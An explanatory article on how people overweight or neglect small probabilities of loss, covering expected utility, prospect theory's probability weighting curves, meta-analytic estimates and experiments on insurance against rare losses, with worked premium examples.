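# How people weigh small probabilities of catastrophe: overweighting, neglect and estimates of AI risk

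## What does it mean to give a small probability too much or too little weight?

Some unlikely events would matter a great deal if they happened, such as a house fire, a lottery win, a reactor accident or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge such events and act on those judgments, mostly through laboratory gambles and insurance purchases. They have found that in some settings people act as if an unlikely event were much more likely than it is, and in others as if it could not happen.

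A single household can give some small probabilities too much weight and others too little. It buys a lottery ticket, although tickets return less on average than they cost. It pays extra for a low deductible (the part of a claim that the policyholder bears) on its car insurance, to avoid a loss of a few hundred dollars that it could absorb. Yet it has no flood insurance, although it could lose the house in a flood. According to *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It*, an October 2026 article by the US Government Accountability Office, 86% of high-risk properties have no flood insurance. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) recounts how the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage tried in 1948 to explain why the same person would both gamble and buy insurance.

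To tell whether any of the household's choices are mistakes, an observer needs a standard of comparison and some idea of what the household believes, in addition to seeing what it chooses.

### Expected value, expected utility and the fair premium

A household might have a 1-in-1,000 chance this year of a fire that would cost it $100,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* distinguishes between a probability as a person's own degree of belief, as an objective chance, and as the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Here, 1 in 1,000 is what the evidence warrants, though the household may believe something else.

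The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.001 × (−$100,000) + 0.999 × $0, or −$100. The actuarially fair premium for full cover is $100, the price at which an insurer would break even on average. An insurer with 100,000 such customers would collect $10 million in premiums and expect to pay out about $10 million for about 100 fires. Actual premiums are higher because insurers have costs, so most people who buy insurance accept a loss in expected value.

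Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define a risk-neutral person as someone who is indifferent between a gamble and receiving its expected monetary value for certain. Such a person would pay at most $100 for the fire policy. A risk-averse person prefers the certain amount, and so would be willing to pay more than $100.

Expected utility theory explains the difference by how much money is worth to the person who has it. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. The theory replaces each sum of money x with its utility u(x), a measure of how much the person values ending up with x, and then averages as before, so expected utility is the sum of p × u(x) over all outcomes. If utility rises more slowly as wealth grows, losing twice as much money lowers utility by more than twice as much.

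Suppose, as Bernoulli did, that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. The most that a household with wealth W should pay for the fire policy is then the premium P that solves

ln(W − P) = 0.999 × ln(W) + 0.001 × ln(W − 100,000).

P is about $105 for a household worth $1 million, $139 for one worth $200,000, and $319 for one worth $105,000, which the fire would leave with $5,000. All three households believe that the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000 and give the fire exactly that weight.

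This explanation works for ruinous losses but not for small ones. If the household worth $200,000 has a 1-in-10 chance of losing $500, the fair premium is $50, and under the same formula it should pay at most $50.06. Using a more sharply curved utility function does not help much. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that someone who at every level of wealth turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must, under expected utility, also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes this as a troubling implication of the theory. People's preference for low deductibles therefore probably has some other explanation.

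### Four explanations of the same choice

Suppose one household pays $300 for the fire policy and another refuses the same policy at $50. At least four different things could explain these choices, so the choices alone don't show that the first household gave the fire too much weight or that the second gave it too little.

A household may misjudge how likely an event is. Overestimation here means believing the event is more likely than it is. A household may also judge the probability correctly but let the event count for more or less than that probability when it makes a choice. An outcome's influence on a choice is its decision weight, and overweighting means giving it a decision weight above its believed probability. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, modelled choice as a judgment of probability followed by a weighting of it. Barberis, in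 *The Psychology of Tail Events*, shows how errors in the two steps can compound. In his example, a person judges an event with a true probability of 0.001 to have a probability of 0.002, then gives it a weight greater than 0.002.

A household may also never consider the fire, or may dismiss it as too improbable to think about. Or it may be responding correctly to its own stakes, as the household worth $105,000 was. The table shows both choices under each explanation. In the rows on belief and decision weight, the household is risk-neutral so that nothing else affects the price.

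| Explanation | Pays $300 | Refuses to pay $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | Believes the chance is at least 3 in 1,000 | Believes the chance is below 1 in 2,000 |
| Decision weight differs from belief | Believes 1 in 1,000, acts as if it were 3 in 1,000 | Believes 1 in 1,000, acts as if it were below 1 in 2,000 |
| Risk not considered | Buys only because a lender requires it | Never thinks about fire, or dismisses it |
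| Response to stakes | Has $105,000 and would be nearly ruined | Has $200,000 and expects relief to cover all but $30,000 of the loss, so the policy is worth about $33 to it |

The lender in the third row is realistic. Most American homeowners in flood zones have to buy flood insurance, and very few outside them buy it, according to Marketplace's *As climate change causes more flooding, most American homes aren't protected* (2026). Owning a policy is therefore weak evidence of how the owner weighs the risk.

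In a laboratory, the experimenter can rule out wrong beliefs by stating the probability. *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) shows that outside the laboratory it can be impossible to tell wrong beliefs from probability weighting. Suppose researchers estimate the chance of a loss at 3%, but customers act as if it were 7%. The customers may believe the chance is 7%, or they may believe it is 3% and weight it as 7%. When only one loss is possible, both explanations predict the same purchases, so no amount of purchase data can distinguish them.

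When people face two possible losses, their choices can show whether they are overweighting a probability or are mistaken about it. In the standard modern theory of decision weights, the weight of a loss depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. In the curve that Barseghyan and colleagues used, a loss with a probability of 9.1% has a weight of about 15% if it is the larger of two equally likely losses, but only about 4% if it is the smaller. A mistaken belief does not depend on rank. Someone who wrongly thinks that a car accident has a 15% chance thinks so whether the deductible on their home policy is larger or smaller than the one on their car policy.

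Wrong beliefs and decision weights therefore imply different patterns of insurance purchases. Under rank-dependent weighting, a customer who raises one deductible above the other abruptly gives that loss much more weight, which is a reason to keep the two equal. Barseghyan and colleagues simulated 5,000 customers choosing deductibles for two kinds of loss. The correlation between a customer's two deductibles was 0.05 when wrong beliefs drove the choices and 0.70 when decision weights did. Even the best-fitting model of wrong beliefs could not reproduce the clustering. The simulation shows that the two causes can be separated in principle, but not which one drives real households' choices. It also does not cover people who never considered the risk.

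Asking people what they believe would be more direct, but Barberis notes that reliable data on beliefs are hard to get. The indirect evidence leans towards decision weights, at least in investing. Barberis cites a finding that Americans in Catholic regions favour lottery-like assets more than those in Protestant regions do, and suggests that Protestants are just as drawn to these assets but hold back because their church disapproves of gambling. Other readings are possible, since the two groups may also differ in their beliefs about the odds. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, in *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, conclude more directly that the choices they studied reflect preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability or finance.

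### How small is small?

Probabilities below about 1 in 100 are hard to tell apart intuitively, so the following table puts them on a scale. Each row is one tenth as likely as the row above it. The second column gives the run of heads with a fair coin whose probability is closest.

| Probability | Heads in a row | Picking one given second out of | Fair premium on a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
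| 1 in 10 | 3 | 10 seconds | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 1 minute 40 seconds | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 17 minutes | $100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 2 hours 47 minutes | $10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17 | 28 hours | $1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 12 days | 10 cents |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 | 116 days | 1 cent |

Some familiar chances fit on this scale. Barseghyan and colleagues calibrated their simulation to data on real policyholders and gave each loss a mean probability of 9.1%, close to the top row. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Surface Tension*, the official American flood zone begins at a 1% chance of flooding a year. At the far end, a lottery ticket has about a 1 in 14 million chance of matching all six numbers drawn from 49.

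A probability of 0.1% is ten times 0.01%, just as 50% is ten times 5%. But a reader could easily take 0.1% and 0.01% for the same thing, because they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who confuses them will misprice the fire policy by a factor of ten, a larger error than any in the example of the $300 premium.

A probability also needs a period of time. If an event has the same chance p every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one occurrence in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% yearly chance of flooding becomes 26% over a 30-year mortgage. The 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of fire becomes about 3% over 30 years and nearly 8% over 80. Multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years is a good approximation when the product is small, but for a 1% risk over a century it gives 100%, when the true figure is 63%. Two people who quote "1 in 1,000" and "3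 in 100" for the same house may agree, if one means this year and the other means the whole mortgage.

### What would count as an error

Saying that someone gives an outcome too much or too little weight assumes a standard for how much weight it should have. The usual standard is expected utility theory, in which an outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The 2022 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in choosing means to one's ends. People often don't follow the theory, but that does not settle whether they should.

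One defence of expected utility theory is that maximising expected utility is profitable over many gambles. This argument suits an insurer with 100,000 policies better than a household with one house, and it is weakest for a catastrophe that could happen only once. A more influential defence derives the theory from axioms about preference. The most important of these is independence, and Starmer reconstructs the argument that the economist Paul Samuelson gave for it in 1952. Suppose a person picks one of two gambles, and then a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the person gets the chosen gamble, and if it lands tails, the person gets a fixed prize regardless of the choice. Since the choice matters only on heads, the person should pick the same gamble as they would without the coin.

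If the fixed prize is nothing and the coin lands heads one time in a thousand, the same argument implies that a preference between two gambles should stay the same when the chance of playing either one becomes a thousand times smaller. Decision weights that shrink more slowly than probabilities can reverse that preference.

Not everyone accepts the independence axiom, and many people make choices that violate it. The 2022 entry describes four challenges to expected utility: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and forms of risk aversion that no utility curve can represent. Some philosophers would also round very small probabilities down to zero.

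How clearly a choice is mistaken therefore depends on its cause. A household that responds to its own stakes makes no error. Overestimation is an error under any of these theories, though a household with poor information may not be to blame. Overweighting is harder to judge, as Barberis says. His example is a person who prefers a 0.001 chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, and who also prefers paying $5 to facing a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. A utility curve that flattens throughout is consistent with paying to avoid the loss but not with preferring the gamble to the certain $5. Friedman and Savage made utility theory fit both kinds of choice by letting the curve steepen over part of its range, while a theory of decision weights explains both by the extra weight the person gives to the unlikely gain or loss of $5,000. Neither account shows that the person would choose differently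 after thinking it over.

Failing to consider a risk is an error only when the risk was worth considering. No one can review every 1-in-10-million hazard, and no one should try when the possible loss is $100,000, because the expected cost is only one cent. But a household that gives as little thought to a 1-in-100 annual chance of the same loss overlooks an expected cost of $1,000 a year.

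## How do people weigh a small probability that is stated to them?

When an experimenter states the odds, a person who prices a gamble with a 5% chance as though the chance were 13% is probably overweighting that chance rather than misjudging how likely it is. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman collected such prices from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble, its expected value and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list of amounts narrowed the range. The price was the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest the student rejected.

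The table shows the median prices of four gambles. A negative price is the sure loss that the students found as bad as the gamble.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median price | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Seeks it |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Avoids it |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Avoids it |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Seeks it |

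Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. The first row resembles buying a lottery ticket and the third resembles buying insurance, so a household that does both fits the pattern. In the second row, people give up expected value to avoid a small chance of winning nothing, while in the fourth they gamble for a small chance of losing nothing.

Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. When the probability was 10% or less, 78% of their choices about gains were risk-seeking and 80% of their choices about losses were risk-averse. But individual answers were not very consistent. When a student priced the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between the two prices was only about 0.55.

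### Pricing a gamble with prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. The theory assumes that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, whereas expected utility theory assumes that they value their final wealth. Under prospect theory, a household with $200,000 that pays a $300 premium evaluates a loss of $300, not its remaining wealth of $199,700.

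A value function v(x) then turns each gain or loss into a measure of how good or bad it feels. With the median estimates from the 1992 experiment, it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar matters a little less, so losing $200 is about 1.84 times as bad as losing $100. The factor of 2.25 measures loss aversion, the tendency for losses to count for more than equal gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues pooled 607 estimates of this factor from 150 articles and found an average between 1.8 and 2.1.

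The last ingredient is the probability weighting function w(p), which turns a stated probability into a decision weight. The weight is 0 for an impossible outcome and 1 for a certain one. In between, the function has the shape of an inverted S, above p for small probabilities and below p for larger ones. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, put the crossing point at about one third. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the shape to people being most sensitive to changes in probability near 0 and 1. An increase from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, therefore counts for more than an increase from 30% to 40%. The extra weight on the increase to 100% is one source of the certainty effect, the extra value people give to a sure thing.

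The steepness near zero also appears in choices where no option is a sure thing. Tversky and Kahneman cite an earlier result of Prelec's, in which most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Most also preferred a gamble with a 1% chance of $30,000 and a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. The second choice adds a 32% chance of $20,000 to both options in the first, so under the independence axiom the preference should not have changed. It changes if the step from 1% to 2% carries more weight than the step from 33% to 34%.

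The predicted price of a simple gamble is the sure sum whose value equals the value of the prize multiplied by its weight. For a 5% chance of $100, v(100) is 57.5 and w(0.05) is 0.132. Their product is 7.6, which is the value of a sure $10. The same steps give $77, −$8 and −$83 for the other three gambles in the table. These predictions are close to the students' prices except for the first gamble, which the students priced at $14. But this is a weak test because Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from these same students.

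The theory gives a maximum premium of about $440 for the fire policy, which covers a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000. Loss aversion does not affect this figure, since the premium and the fire are both losses. The weighting curve is therefore more than enough to explain why the household pays $300.

### Why an outcome's rank matters

The 1979 version applied the weighting function to each outcome's probability separately. Barberis points out that it was designed for gambles with at most two nonzero outcomes. With more outcomes, it can give absurd results. Suppose a gamble has 100 equally likely prizes, all between $100 and $101. Each prize has a 1% chance, which the 1992 curve for gains gives a weight of 0.055. The weights add up to 5.5, so the gamble would be worth more than five times its best prize.

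Tversky and Kahneman solved the problem by using an idea that the economist John Quiggin had published in 1982. They ranked the outcomes and applied the curve to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a gain is w(the chance of doing at least this well) minus w(the chance of doing better). For losses, the ranking starts from the worst outcome. Customers in the simulation by Barseghyan and colleagues kept their two deductibles equal because they used this rank-dependent weighting.

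Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the method with one roll of a die. The player wins the number of dollars shown if it is even and pays that number if it is odd. Each face has a probability of 0.167, but the weights differ:

| Outcome | How the weight arises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Win $6 | w(1/6) | 0.239 |
| Win $4 | w(1/3) − w(1/6) | 0.097 |
| Win $2 | w(1/2) − w(1/3) | 0.085 |
| Lose $1 | w(1/2) − w(1/3) | 0.105 |
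| Lose $3 | w(1/3) − w(1/6) | 0.119 |
| Lose $5 | w(1/6) | 0.231 |

The two most extreme outcomes have more weight than their probability, and the other four have less. Multiplying the weights by the values and adding gives +1.64 for the gains and −3.08 for the losses. The total is negative, so a person with these parameters would refuse to play, even though the game pays 50 cents on average. The refusal is due to loss aversion, since without the factor of 2.25 the total would be slightly positive.

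Because the 1992 version of the theory ranks outcomes, it gives extra weight only to unlikely outcomes that are also extreme, as Barberis notes. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 has a weight of 0.040 if that is the worst possible outcome. If there is also a separate 1% chance of losing $100,000, the weight of the $10,000 loss falls to 0.023.

### Three formulas for the curve

Researchers have drawn the inverted S with several formulas. Tversky and Kahneman used

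w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values bend the curve more.

Prelec proposed

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

This curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the value of α. Prelec derived it from axioms about preferences, and other theorists later found simpler conditions that lead to the same family of curves. One such condition, reduction invariance, concerns two-stage gambles. Suppose a person is indifferent between a prize that requires winning two successive draws, with chances p and q, and the same prize on a single draw with chance r. Under reduction invariance, the person remains indifferent if all three chances are squared or cubed. In *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016) found that people's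 choices supported the condition.

A third formula, linear in log-odds, is easiest to understand through odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not:

w / (1 − w) = δ × (p / (1 − p))^γ.

Here γ is a person's sensitivity to probability, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. A 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. With γ at 0.68 and δ at 0.98, the odds become about 1 to 23, which is a weight of 0.041.

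Within the range that experiments cover, the choice of formula makes little difference. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory functional menagerie*, fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and model of random choice to experimental data, and the best one used Prelec's curve. The curve's general shape also doesn't depend on assuming the correct value function. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* (Wu and Gonzalez, 1996) reports tests that work for any value function, and these also show a curve whose bend reverses at a probability of about 0.40.

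### What the formulas imply below one percent

The next table extends each curve to much smaller probabilities. It uses an illustrative α of 0.65 for Prelec's curve and the parameters from the example above for the log-odds curve.

| Stated probability | Tversky–Kahneman, gains (0.61) | Tversky–Kahneman, losses (0.69) | Prelec (0.65) | Log-odds (0.68, 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
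| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.0084 | 0.030 | 0.0089 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00022 | 0.000072 | 0.0040 | 0.000082 |

At a probability of 1%, Prelec's weight is about a fifth larger than Tversky and Kahneman's weight for gains. At one in a million, it is more than 18 times as large as their weight for gains and about 56 times as large as their weight for losses, which is the relevant one for a catastrophe. The fair premium for insurance against a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100,000 is 10 cents. An otherwise risk-neutral household would pay up to $7 with Tversky and Kahneman's weight for losses and up to $404 with Prelec's weight.

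The formulas diverge at small probabilities because their weights approach zero at different rates. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula with γ at 0.61, making a very small probability ten times smaller divides its weight by about four, however small the probability already is. The log-odds formula behaves similarly. Under Prelec's formula, the divisor shrinks as the probability falls, from 2.3 between 1% and 0.1% to about 1.9 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

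Better parameter estimates would not remove the disagreement. If the log-odds formula and a two-parameter version of Prelec's both use a sensitivity of 0.68 and an elevation of 0.98, they give a 1% chance weights of 0.041 and 0.056 respectively, but their weights for a one-in-a-million chance differ 28-fold. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) observe in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* that only extreme probabilities can distinguish the two curves, and that experiments rarely include such probabilities for practical reasons. Cost is an obvious one, since a one-in-a-million chance has an expected value of a dollar only if the prize is $1 million.

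Even the figures for 1% are based on little evidence. Tversky and Kahneman called their formula a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%. The lowest probability their students saw was 1%, in four simple gambles. The median prices were $10 for a 1% chance of winning $200, $12 for the same chance of winning $400, −$3 for a 1% chance of losing $200 and −$14 for the same chance of losing $400, which are between 1.5% and 5% of the amount at stake.

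Kahneman and Tversky were more cautious in 1979, when they drew their curve with a break at each end and wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) quotes the passage at length. The 1992 version needed a continuous curve for ranking to work, so the formula no longer included the breaks. Tversky and Kahneman still warned in the text that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

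Al-Nowaihi and Dhami show that, under all the standard formulas, the ratio of weight to probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so none of these formulas can describe the many people who treat a tiny risk as zero. Prelec's formula can produce neglect near zero if α is above 1, but then the curve has the wrong shape everywhere else. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami instead join pieces of several Prelec curves, so that the weight falls below the probability near zero and rises above it at somewhat larger probabilities. Researchers still have to find out where each person's curve changes direction.

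A single curve may not describe how people weigh probabilities. *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (Rablen, 2023) reviews insurance experiments in which some people paid far more than the fair price to avoid a rare loss, while many others wanted to pay nothing. An average of the two groups would describe few people. Individual curves also vary at ordinary probabilities. Rablen cites an experiment in which 83 of 124 people had a curve that bends only one way and lies entirely below the diagonal, which means they gave even small chances less weight than their probability.

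### What 812 estimates have in common

Imai and colleagues pooled 812 published estimates of prospect theory's parameters, apart from loss aversion, from 166 papers covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. About 80% of the estimates came from students. The average sensitivity to probability was 0.68, with a 95% credible interval from 0.66 to 0.70. The average elevation was 0.98, close to neutral, so people were generally neither optimistic nor pessimistic about chance.

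The direction of the effect is among the most secure findings in this literature. Imai and colleagues calculate a 99.2% probability that a new study of gains would find a sensitivity below 1, meaning that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The size of the effect is much less certain. The interval from 0.66 to 0.70 is for the average across studies, and results from individual studies vary far more. About 8% of the raw estimates were above 1, although most of these were imprecise.

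The way a study asked its questions was the best single predictor of its result. Some experiments ask people to choose between two gambles, while others, like the 1992 experiment, ask them to compare one gamble with a list of sure amounts. Sensitivity was on average 0.17 lower in studies that used such lists, and 0.11 lower when the money was hypothetical.

Such a difference matters more at smaller probabilities. Under the log-odds formula, lowering the sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.51 roughly doubles the weight of a 1% chance but multiplies the weight of a one-in-a-million chance by about ten. Imai and colleagues warn that studies using different methods may also differ in other ways, but they cite an experiment by Bouchouicha and colleagues that supports a causal effect of lists.

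Together, the study characteristics that Imai and colleagues recorded, including method, country, type of participant and kind of reward, explained only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.68 is defensible as an average for gambles at ordinary odds, but it would be a poor prediction for a particular group of people, and it doesn't measure how anyone weighs a one-in-a-million risk.

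### Is the curve a preference?

Prospect theory treats the weighting function as part of a person's preferences. If so, the same person should show the same curve however an experimenter asks. But the curve changes with the method, which has encouraged a different explanation, that the curve comes from how people process numbers.

Khaw, Li and Woodford set out to explain why people often turn down very small bets at better than fair odds, a puzzle close to the one in Rabin's proof. Their model, as Imai and colleagues summarise it, supposes that people perceive the amounts of money imprecisely. The three economists later applied this idea to probabilities.

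A simplified model shows how imprecision could produce the weighting curve. Suppose a person reads a stated probability whose log-odds are L, but forms an impression of L that includes a random error with variance σ². From experience, the person expects log-odds to average m, with variance s². The best guess combines the impression with the expectation, and on average it equals

γL + (1 − γ)m, where γ = s² / (s² + σ²).

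This is the log-odds formula, with ln δ equal to (1 − γ)m. A sensitivity (γ) of 0.68 requires an error variance a little under half of s², and an elevation (δ) near 1 requires the person to expect roughly even chances. Someone who perceived the number perfectly would have a γ of 1 and weight the probability exactly as stated. On this account, the curve reflects a sensible response to poor information rather than a special liking for long shots or dread of rare losses.

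Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber looked for evidence of this in cognitive uncertainty, their term for people's doubts about their own answers. According to Imai and colleagues, Enke and Graeber's survey measures of this uncertainty predict how insensitive people are to probability in choice lists. Herold and Netzer (2023) describe the reasoning in *Second-best probability weighting*. A person who starts out believing that all probabilities are equally likely, and then receives an uncertain signal, will settle on a figure between the signal and one half, which is closer to one half the less certain the signal is.

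If people compromise between a stated probability and one half, the weight they give to tiny probabilities depends on the scale they use. Suppose they take a plain average, with nine tenths of the weight on the stated probability and one tenth on one half. A 1% chance then counts as 5.9%, close to the weight that Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives it for gains. But a one-in-a-million chance counts as 5.0%, so a risk-neutral household would pay $5,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100,000, which is hard to believe. If people compromise on the log-odds scale instead, the weight keeps falling towards zero as the stated probability falls, and the household would pay about $8. Both versions fit behaviour at 1%, so support for the noise account at ordinary probabilities does not show how people treat very small ones. Neither version produces outright neglect, which needs a further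 step, such as deciding to stop considering the risk.

Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin add that the curve should change with experience, because people perceive most precisely the probabilities they expect to meet often. In their experiments, the prices people put on gambles were more sensitive to probabilities that had come up frequently. Most people seldom have to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, so on this account they should do it badly, and an underwriter who handles such figures every day should do it better. There would be no reason to expect this difference if the curve reflected a fixed preference.

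In a 2024 paper, Ryan Oprea tested a more radical idea, that the fourfold pattern has little to do with risk. Oprea compared ordinary gambles with riskless counterparts called mirrors. For example, five of 100 boxes might contain $100 each while the rest are empty. The gamble pays the contents of one box drawn at random. The mirror pays the average of all the boxes, which is $5 for certain. People should price the mirror at $5 whatever they feel about risk, but Oprea found much the same distortions in the prices of mirrors as in the prices of gambles. This suggests that people misprice gambles because they find them hard to evaluate.

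Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues disputed the conclusion in a 2025 comment, arguing that many participants had not understood the instructions and that those who had did not treat mirrors like gambles. This objection is serious because anyone who mistook a mirror for a gamble would price it like one, and the matching prices would then not be evidence for the complexity explanation. The 1992 experiment also counts against the simplest version of Oprea's explanation. Tversky and Kahneman's computer displayed the expected value of every gamble, so the students didn't have to calculate it, yet nearly all of them showed the fourfold pattern. They may still have been unsure how to use the figure, so a broader version of the complexity explanation could still be right.

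The complexity account makes no definite prediction about the weight people give a one-in-a-million chance. It does imply that the distortion should shrink when the problem is made easier, and should appear even when there is no risk. Imai and colleagues cite a study in which Oprea and Ferdinand Vieder showed people sample draws from gambles whose odds they already knew. The draws added no information, yet the insensitivity to probability disappeared. If the insensitivity were a fixed preference, we would not expect the draws to remove it, but the result leaves open whether they improved people's understanding or simply drew their attention to the common outcome.

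The evidence therefore favours the view that at least part of the curve comes from how people process numbers, though some of it may still reflect preference. Noise alone can also explain why one person's answers vary from day to day, but so could a stable preference combined with occasional careless choices.

### Should anyone correct the weights?

If the probability weighting curve reflects true preferences, an adviser who has explained the odds has no error left to correct. A household that understands a 1-in-1,000 risk and still wants to pay $300 to remove it is getting what it wants, although its choices may violate the independence axiom. If the curve comes from noise or complexity, the same household is making a mistake by its own standards, and a clearer presentation of the odds should change its mind. Herold and Netzer quote a proposal by Colin Camerer and colleagues for making the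 odds clearer, which is to have people picture drawing one ball from a swimming pool full of balls.

Herold and Netzer argue that correcting the probability weights could make choices worse. In prospect theory, the value function flattens as gains and losses grow, so large amounts count for less than they should. In nearly fair gambles, large amounts usually come with small probabilities. Extra weight on small probabilities therefore offsets the flattening, and Herold and Netzer suggest that evolution may have preserved this extra weight for that reason.

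The fire policy shows the danger of correcting only the probability weight. Suppose an adviser persuades a household to give a 1-in-1,000 fire a weight of 0.001, but leaves its value function alone, with an exponent of 0.88. The household would now pay at most $39, so it would turn down cover at the fair premium of $100. It would pay exactly $100 if it gave the fire a weight of about 0.0023. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives 0.0084, nearly four times as much, so on those estimates people more than offset the effect of the value function, and reducing the weight somewhat would help. For a one-in-a-million loss of the same size, the household would pay the fair premium at a weight of about 5 in a million. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives 72 in a million and Prelec's about 4,000 in a million, while a household that ignores the risk gives it zero and would need to increase the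 weight.

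## Why do many people treat a small probability as zero?

A household that refuses fire insurance at half its fair price may be ignoring the risk of fire entirely. Many researchers explain such refusals by a threshold of concern, a probability below which people treat a risk as zero and do not consider protection.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability a person perceives and p* the person's threshold. The rule has two steps:

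- If p is below p*, the person gives the risk a weight of zero and stops there.
- Otherwise, the person weighs the costs and benefits of protection in the usual way.

The same person can overweight one small risk and ignore another. For example, someone might treat any probability below 1 in 500 as zero and weight larger ones using Tversky and Kahneman's curve. They would give a 1-in-100 loss a weight of 0.040, four times its probability, and a 1-in-1,000 loss a weight of zero.

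The highest price someone would pay for insurance reveals more about whether they use a threshold than a refusal to buy at one price. At $1, a person who would pay 90 cents and a person who ignores the risk both refuse. If people weigh probabilities along a smooth curve, the highest price they would pay falls gradually as the probability falls, and rises with the size of the possible loss. If they use a fixed threshold, that price drops abruptly to zero below the threshold, where a larger loss makes no difference. If many people use thresholds, their bids for insurance against one rare loss should form two clusters, one at zero and one well above it.

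### Urns and a simulated farm

In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues asked people to imagine urns filled with blue and red balls. A player who drew a blue ball would lose points unless they had bought insurance for 1 point. The expected loss without insurance was also 1 point for every urn, but people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.

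Because the urn game had no real stakes, the researchers also built a computer game in which players were paid according to their earnings. They managed a farm for five hours, choosing crops, fertilisers and insurance against natural hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, report the same preference in both games. The players said they were not inclined to worry about unlikely hazards, and Kunreuther and Slovic suggest that people have only a "finite reservoir of concern". According to al-Nowaihi and Dhami, who review a 1978 book on this research, people bought much less insurance when the probability of a loss was below a certain level, whether the premium was fair, subsidised or above the fair price.

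Slovic and colleagues considered two explanations: that people ignore probabilities below some threshold, or that each additional point lost hurts less than the one before, as in Tversky and Kahneman's value function. If probabilities are not distorted, that function implies that a player would give up at most 0.83 points to avoid a 1-in-4 chance of losing 4 points, but only 0.39 points to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000. Adding the 1992 weighting curve changes these amounts to 0.99 and 4.4 points, so the player would give up more to avoid the less likely loss. The urn results therefore contradict the full 1992 model but fit both of the proposed explanations. Participants only chose whether to buy insurance at a fixed price, so their choices could not show which explanation was correct.

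Later experiments did not always find the same preference. In *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil gave 118 students in Vienna a similar set of problems, but used money instead of points and the average number of losses per thousand instead of urns. The table lists these problems beside the urn problems, and the last column shows how many of Theil's students chose insurance at the fair price.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the urn game (points) | Loss in Theil's problems (money) | Theil's students who insured |
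|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

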